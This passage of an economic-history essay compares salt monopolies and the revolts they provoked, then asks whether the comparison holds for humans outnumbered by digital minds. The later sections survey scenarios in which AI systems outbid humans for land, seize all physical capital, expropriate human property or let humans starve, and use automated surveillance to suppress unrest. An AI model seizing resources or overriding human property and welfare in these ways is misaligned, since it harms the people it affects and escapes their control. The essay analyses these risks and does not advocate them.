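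The larger revolts tended to come when a ruler took away a cheap supply that a whole region depended on. French kings tried to do this in the south-west in the 1540s and in Normandy in 1639, and in each place both salt makers and consumers stood to lose. Soviet peasants rose in 1930 when the state was taking their land and animals as well as their grain. In China, salt bands supplied leaders and fighters, but Huang Chao's revolt also depended on a famine, and Zhang Shicheng rose when other rebels were already fighting the Yuan.

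British India does not fit the pattern well. The customs line cut off cheap salt across much of the subcontinent, yet no major salt revolt followed. Milder punishments may be part of the reason. An Indian smuggler typically faced a fine or a few weeks in prison, whereas a French rule of 1704 allowed judges to execute armed smugglers for a first offence. There may also have been many small fights along the line whose records nobody has collected in the way historians have for France.

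Revolt also requires strength, which starving Ukrainian villagers no longer had in the winter of 1932–33.

### Burden, unevenness or enforcement

Across countries, the size of the tax burden is a poor predictor of revolt. The Indian salt duty of 1930 cost about two days' wages a year and provoked the Salt March, while a tax about eight times as heavy in Bengal a century earlier led mostly to smuggling.

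The mapping study's comparison with modern petrol spending supports the same conclusion. American households spent about 4 per cent of their pre-tax income on petrol in 2013. French households spent about 5 per cent of their budgets on it in 2022, and roughly half of that was tax. Both shares are a little below the average burden of the salt tax in the French high-tax region. Burdens of this size have coexisted with long periods of calm and with the Yellow Vest protests, which began in France in 2018 over fuel taxes. However, the comparison understates the hardship in old France, because many labourers lived below subsistence and the salt tax took money they needed for food.

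The tax burden matters more within a single country. In France, riots were more common in heavily taxed districts, and Giommoni and colleagues put the difference in total tax between the most and least taxed quarters at about 8 per cent of income per head. NBER reports that taxation took 25 to 30 per cent of average income by the 1780s, so salt was probably about a quarter of what people paid in tax, even where it was most expensive.

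The effect of uneven taxation is harder to isolate, because a wide price gap makes smuggling profitable, brings in guards and shows people how little their neighbours pay. The best evidence that resentment mattered apart from smuggling comes from the Great Fear, the panic of July and August 1789 in which peasants attacked manor houses and burned feudal records. Giommoni and colleagues found that the panic was more likely to start in heavily taxed districts, reached them earlier and covered more of their territory. Peasants who burned a lord's papers were not defending smugglers, but the finding is a correlation across districts, which may have differed in other ways, such as how heavily lords charged their tenants.

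The evidence that enforcement caused the unrest is that clashes rose once the special courts opened. Giommoni and colleagues reply that the riots they study came decades later, and that their result holds when they exclude small incidents that were probably scuffles between smugglers and guards. Both findings can be true if the courts explain the fighting over smuggled salt from 1740, while unequal taxes and bad harvests explain the wider unrest of the 1780s.

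Stronger enforcement does not always cause unrest. The court study by Davoine and colleagues cites research in which the state's growing power to tax reduced indigenous uprisings in the Spanish Empire, and an experiment in which tax enforcement led to violence when the government provided no public services in return. French peasants saw little benefit from their salt tax, and Indian taxpayers in 1923 had watched the Viceroy override their elected representatives.

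On this evidence, enforcement best explains where and when fights broke out, and unevenness explains much of why rulers needed so much enforcement. The Habsburg monopoly would be a useful test, because it was far more uniform than the French one and still raised about 10 per cent of revenue in the eighteenth century. If it was also strictly enforced and caused little trouble, that would be good evidence that unevenness was the main problem in France. Testing this would require counting riots under the Habsburg monopoly as carefully as historians have counted the French ones.

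### Quiet monopolies and the problem of selection

The cases in the table are not a fair sample. Historians write about salt taxes that brought down governments or made heroes, while monopolies that ran without trouble left mostly account books.

Suppose thirty rulers taxed salt and six of them faced a revolt. If historians study all six but only a quarter of the quiet monopolies, readers will find six cases of each kind and conclude that half of all salt taxes led to revolt, when the true share was a fifth. Comparisons between neighbouring places, or between years under the same ruler, are much less prone to this bias. The French border studies therefore deserve more weight than a comparison of, say, France and Bengal.

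Venice had the best-known monopoly that seems to have provoked little unrest. Adshead treats its salt supply as a major institution of the state from about 1250 to 1650. Three boards supervised the trade, and an increasingly closed group of licensed merchants brought the salt to the city by sea. Venice heavily taxed salt bound for its mainland territories when it left the warehouses. According to the London Review of Books, this revenue could reach 30 per cent of the state's total in the early period and was important again towards the end. That is a larger share than the French crown obtained from salt, yet no Venetian salt revolt on the scale of the French revolts of 1548 or 1639 is known.

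Jean-Claude Hocquet, a French historian of Venice and of salt taxes across Europe, offers part of an explanation. He emphasises that the Republic paid merchants well to carry salt home in ships that would otherwise have sailed half empty. This subsidised Venetian shipping and gave merchants who might have become smugglers a reason to support the monopoly. The revenue column misses such benefits to suppliers because it counts only what reached the treasury.

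Venice also used force against competitors, fighting Padua in 1304 and Ferrara in 1482–84, both times partly to stop them making salt. Some of the violence was therefore war between states. The wars probably left Venice's customers with less access to cheap salt. Its mainland subjects may have stayed quiet because their salt was affordable or because they had no alternative, and it is hard to tell which without data on prices and wages.

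Some monopolies seem uncontroversial only because people have forgotten the conflicts they caused. The Swiss cantons still own the company that holds the country's salt monopoly, which few people outside Switzerland have heard of. But the peasants who rebelled against Lucerne and Bern in 1653 demanded lower salt taxes, among other things.

### Giving up the revenue or changing the method

Rulers usually changed the method of collection rather than abolish the tax. The Song took over the Tang system, British officials replaced the customs line with a duty at the source, and the Soviet government responded to famine with fixed quotas. France abolished its salt tax under popular pressure, but brought in a lower, uniform one sixteen years later.

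A new method of collection could raise more money without a higher price. Adshead reports an estimate that only 4 per cent of Chinese salt escaped tax in 1922, when the foreign-run Inspectorate was collecting it. A century earlier, smugglers had supplied half the customers in the Lianghuai district. The estimate is probably too low, since officials could hardly have measured the salt that peasants scraped from their own fields, or all the salt that warlords seized. Even a figure several times higher would have been a large improvement. Strauss writes that no one in 1913 had expected the tax to yield much more than the interest on the foreign loan.

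Adshead held that full salt administrations tend to appear in "the adolescence or senescence of central power". This pattern fits the Tang court after its civil war, the East India Company in newly conquered Bengal, and China in 1913. It fits British India after 1882 less well, because that government was neither new nor weak. The British kept the salt duty partly because they ruled a subject population and needed the cooperation of the landowners and merchants on whom higher direct taxes would have fallen.

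The lasting repeals came when governments had other income. Adshead puts India's salt revenue at £6 million in 1882–83, which was about 9 per cent of a gross revenue of roughly £70 million. Adshead's own total is £26 million, which would make the share 23 per cent, but that total probably leaves out the land tax and other receipts. By the 1920s the share was smaller still, and an independent government could afford to lose it. The French republic of 1848, by contrast, could not spare the money.

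Russia's government gave up its salt duty but still tried to recover the revenue it had lost. In February 1646 the ministers of the young Tsar Alexis put a duty of 20 kopecks on each *pud* of salt (about 16 kilos) and dropped some direct taxes in exchange. People bought less salt, and fish reportedly rotted on the Volga because curing it had become too expensive. The government withdrew the duty in December 1647, then demanded the direct taxes it had not collected for 1646 and 1647, on top of those for 1648.

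In June 1648 guards in Moscow drove back a crowd that was trying to give the tsar a petition against corrupt officials. Rioters looted the houses of leading ministers and killed Nazar Chistoy, the official they blamed for the salt duty. The tsar handed another hated official over to the crowd and sent his chief minister, Boris Morozov, into exile for a few months.

Historians call the Moscow uprising of 1648 the Salt Riot, although the salt duty had been abolished half a year earlier. The victims included the man behind the duty, so people had not forgotten it. But they were most immediately angry about having to pay three years of direct taxes at once, and about the officials who collected them. Abolishing a salt tax brings relief only if the government does not raise the same money in other ways.

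## Whether the comparison holds for humans outnumbered by digital minds

The rulers who taxed salt or took grain were human and needed their subjects' work. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) consider a future in which rulers are neither human nor dependent on human work. Digital minds, which run on computers and don't need food or salt, could outnumber people, earn most of the income and hold most political power. If they also controlled farmland, energy and food production, they could charge humans heavily for food and other things that only humans need.

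A tax on food would suit a majority of digital minds because they would pay none of it, whereas they would have to pay a tax on electricity. Most French nobles, by contrast, paid the gabelle themselves.

Unlike early modern rulers, a government of digital minds could probably observe its subjects' incomes, so it could tax humans directly. It might still prefer a food tax because, as Guan Zhong argued, people protest less about a price than about an open levy. A private food monopoly without the power to tax would have to raise money through its prices.

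### Who has argued something close

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy and the state without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces human workers and officials. In the worst case, which the paper calls absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. AI systems "might outcompete humans for crucial scarce resources" such as land and energy, and the resulting inflation could make necessities unaffordable. Markets might also stop supplying resource-intensive goods to humans with little to spend. This could happen even if the AI systems were not conscious and did not plot against anyone.

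*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a similar possible future. Robots gain legal rights and become the main producers, consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing crops. Humans protest, "but they have no economic or political power", and most of them starve, though nobody intended it. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) offers a partial precedent in the role of biofuels in recent famines, when food and fuel competed for the same resources.

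The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful. In his book *The Age of Em*, software emulations of human brains, or "ems", work for near-subsistence wages while humans "live comfortably on the margins of the em society". He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that humans would all have to retire but would be collectively rich. Ems would crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

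In Hanson's scenario, humans depend on keeping their property. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), agreed that people who owned most of the assets would still be in charge even if they were outnumbered, but he doubted that ems would let them keep those assets. In another Econlib exchange, he supposed that each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity. Because ems think so fast, he put the chance at about 40 per cent per human year. Hanson replied that he was offering "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees.

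Caplan's 40 per cent requires about a hundred em generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, a year would contain only forty 25-year generations, and the annual risk would fall to 18 per cent. Even so, humans would have less than one chance in seven of keeping their property for ten years. The 0.5 per cent risk per generation is only a supposition, and human property would be much safer if ems feared that seizing it would endanger their own.

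None of these writers compares the prospect with a salt monopoly, so the parallels below are extrapolations from the historical cases. The scenarios may also never happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted AI progress.

### A markup and a bidding war

Only humans would buy the food, but both humans and digital minds would want the land and energy used to produce it. Food could become expensive either because a monopolist raised its price, as the French crown did with salt, or because digital minds offered more for the land.

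Suppose that a hectare feeds eight people, rents for 200 coins a year and costs another 800 to farm.

| Coins a year | At first | Food monopoly | Digital minds bid for land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per hectare | 200 | 200 | 5,200 |
| Other costs | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Seller's markup | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Food for one person | 125 | 750 | 750 |

A family would pay the same in the last two columns, but the remedies differ. A competitor or a price cap can remove a markup, but if the government capped the price of food at 125 coins while solar companies were offering 5,200 for the land, farmers would stop growing food. An observer could tell the cases apart by comparing the price of food with what the same land, energy and labour could earn in other uses, since any excess is markup.

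Ownership matters too. Humans who owned the hectare would collect the extra 5,000 coins in rent if digital minds bid for it, but a monopolist would keep the markup. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, derives a formula for how much of a scarce good each group obtains in a competitive market:

share obtained = (1 − δ)μ + δε

Here ε is the group's share of the scarce asset, such as land, and μ is its share of all other purchasing power. δ is the fraction of spending that goes to the scarce good, after people have bought what machines make cheaply. When δ is a half and humans have 1 per cent of other purchasing power, they get 0.5 per cent of the land's services if they own no land and 25.5 per cent if they own half of it.

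Song also finds that automation raises rents only if total spending on automated goods falls. If computing became ten times cheaper and buyers used twenty times as much, they would spend twice as much on computing and have less left to bid for land. This offers little reassurance about food, because automated goods in the model use no land, whereas solar farms and data centres do. The model also assumes that consumers can get by on ever smaller amounts of the scarce good, which is reasonable for desirable locations but not for food. Song used AI tools extensively and states in the paper that the proofs need a final manual check, though the formula for shares follows from the budget equations in a few lines.

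Other writers expect physical goods to become cheaper. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), AI solves the problems of energy and manufacturing, so the cost of physical services collapses. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a set of expert forecasts, suggests that energy might limit the number of digital minds only once there are many of them, and that energy supply may grow substantially. Cheap energy would help humans directly and might let them grow food indoors on less land. But by the time digital minds outnumber people, there would already be many of them, so energy could be scarce.

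### What there would be to tax

Salt taxes raised money because the people who paid them had incomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that AI labour could push human wages below subsistence. People without wages would live on investments or state payments. For those on state payments, a food tax would only take back part of that money, and the state could get the same result by paying them less.

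Retired investors like Hanson's could pay a food tax, but they might not be worth taxing. If humans received 2 per cent of all income, a tax of 6.4 per cent, the average burden in the French high-tax region, would bring in 0.13 per cent of all income. The French crown, in contrast, got between a seventh and a fifth of its revenue from salt. As digital minds grew richer, the fiscal reason to overcharge humans would weaken, and feeding them for free would take a smaller share of the economy.

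A single company could still have a strong motive, because 2 per cent of a huge economy is a lot of money for one seller. The nearest historical parallel would be the licensed salt merchants of Lianghuai, who made large profits under a government that took a share.

Digital minds that ignored human property rights would not need to mark up food prices to take human wealth. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers AI that seizes all physical capital and sets human incomes "at its will, potentially at zero". A food monopoly is therefore most likely where the law protects human savings but does not limit the prices humans pay.

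### Whether digital rulers would need humans

Past rulers gave way partly because they needed their subjects. Stalin probably halted collectivisation in March 1930 because he needed peasants to sow the spring crop. Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers gave states reasons to provide schools and political rights. They compare an AI-powered state to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can neglect its citizens.

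Rulers' dependence on their subjects never protected them completely. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes a pre-industrial economy in which population grew until an extra worker produced only enough to live on. In economic terms, "the marginal human was dispensable". A ruler could need peasants in general and still let many of them die, as the Soviet government did in 1932–33. If rulers no longer depended on their subjects, people would therefore lose a protection that mattered more to whole populations than to particular groups.

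Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that humans and AIs could come to depend on each other through trade. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. In their model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 points once, while each round of trade gives each side 3 points. After 1,667 rounds, a side has more points from trade than it would have gained by attacking.

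They add that if the players valued later gains less, trade would need more rounds to win. This is not quite right, because a constant discount rate limits the total value of trade. Three points a round are worth at most 3/r, where r is the fraction of its value that a payoff loses with each round of delay. Trade can beat the attack only if r is below 0.06 per cent. If the rounds are a day apart, that allows a discount of about 20 per cent a year. But for minds that run 1,000 times faster than people, a day lasts nearly three years, so they would have to be extremely patient.

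The model also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think AIs might hire people even after surpassing them at every task, as long as human workers do not use up the resource AIs are shortest of. If AIs are short of computer chips, they could hire people to maintain their machines and pay them in energy. If they are short of energy, feeding people would be a waste, and the AIs would have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark".

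Salib and Goldstein observe that governments rarely tax foreign companies into ruin, because that would destroy the benefits of trade. Digital minds that profited from human work would likewise have a reason not to starve their workers. They could still charge high prices for food, as the French crown did for salt, even though it needed the labour of the households that bought it.

### How the old checks would work

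Smugglers needed cheap salt nearby and guards who missed most of them. In the invented salt district, the smuggler made 110 coins a trip when guards caught one carrier in ten. If automated surveillance caught nine in ten, he would lose 130 coins a trip, and smuggling would pay only if the legal price were above 15.5 coins, compared with 3.5 before. Human smugglers would need places that digital guards could not watch. Digital minds outside the monopoly might help them, since they could profit by selling food more cheaply, and licensed merchants were among the best smugglers in Qing China. Smuggling would not help in a bidding war, because there would be no cheap supply across the border.

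Coastal villagers could boil seawater for their own salt, but growing food requires land, water and sunlight, and often purchased seed and fertiliser. To grow their own food, humans would therefore need to keep enough farmland and rights to water and energy. Doing so would also protect them against a bidding war, since a family that eats its own crop does not have to pay the market price.

A rising land price tempts owners to sell, and poor owners might have to. Villagers in Tang China pledged their land to buy salt on credit and often lost the land. A law against selling human land to digital minds would prevent this, but it would also deny owners the gain from a high price. The law would last only as long as digital minds respected human property.

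Rebels in the French south-west and in Normandy lost their battles but kept cheap salt, because the crown needed its troops elsewhere. Automated guards could be much cheaper than troops, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with advanced AI might predict and stop unrest before it put any pressure on the government. To gain similar concessions, humans would need to threaten something that digital minds valued, such as power stations or chip factories. Salib and Goldstein raise the possibility of a "dead hand" system that would destroy useful resources if AIs seized power, but a false alarm could destroy the electricity and supplies that humans also relied on.

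Sympathetic officials helped French smugglers until the crown replaced independent judges with ones it could dismiss. Human soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. If digital minds held those posts, humans would need some of them to care about human welfare and be free to act on it. A government could fill every post with copies of one obedient mind, or of a kind one. In Hanson's scenario, most ems are copies of the best few hundred people, so how humans were treated would depend heavily on the sympathies of those few hundred.

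Newspapers around the world reported the Salt March, and some of their readers were voters in Britain, which ruled India. Humans under digital rule would need a similar audience with influence over their rulers. Another country might provide one if digital minds did not control it too, or if its digital citizens disagreed with those in power. Critch and Tsimerman suppose that moral arguments for preserving humans would carry little political weight. Their assumption is less certain for emulations of human brains, which might remember being human and eating bread. But sympathy alone might not lower the price, since the Indian salt duty was higher at the end of 1931 than when Gandhi began his march.
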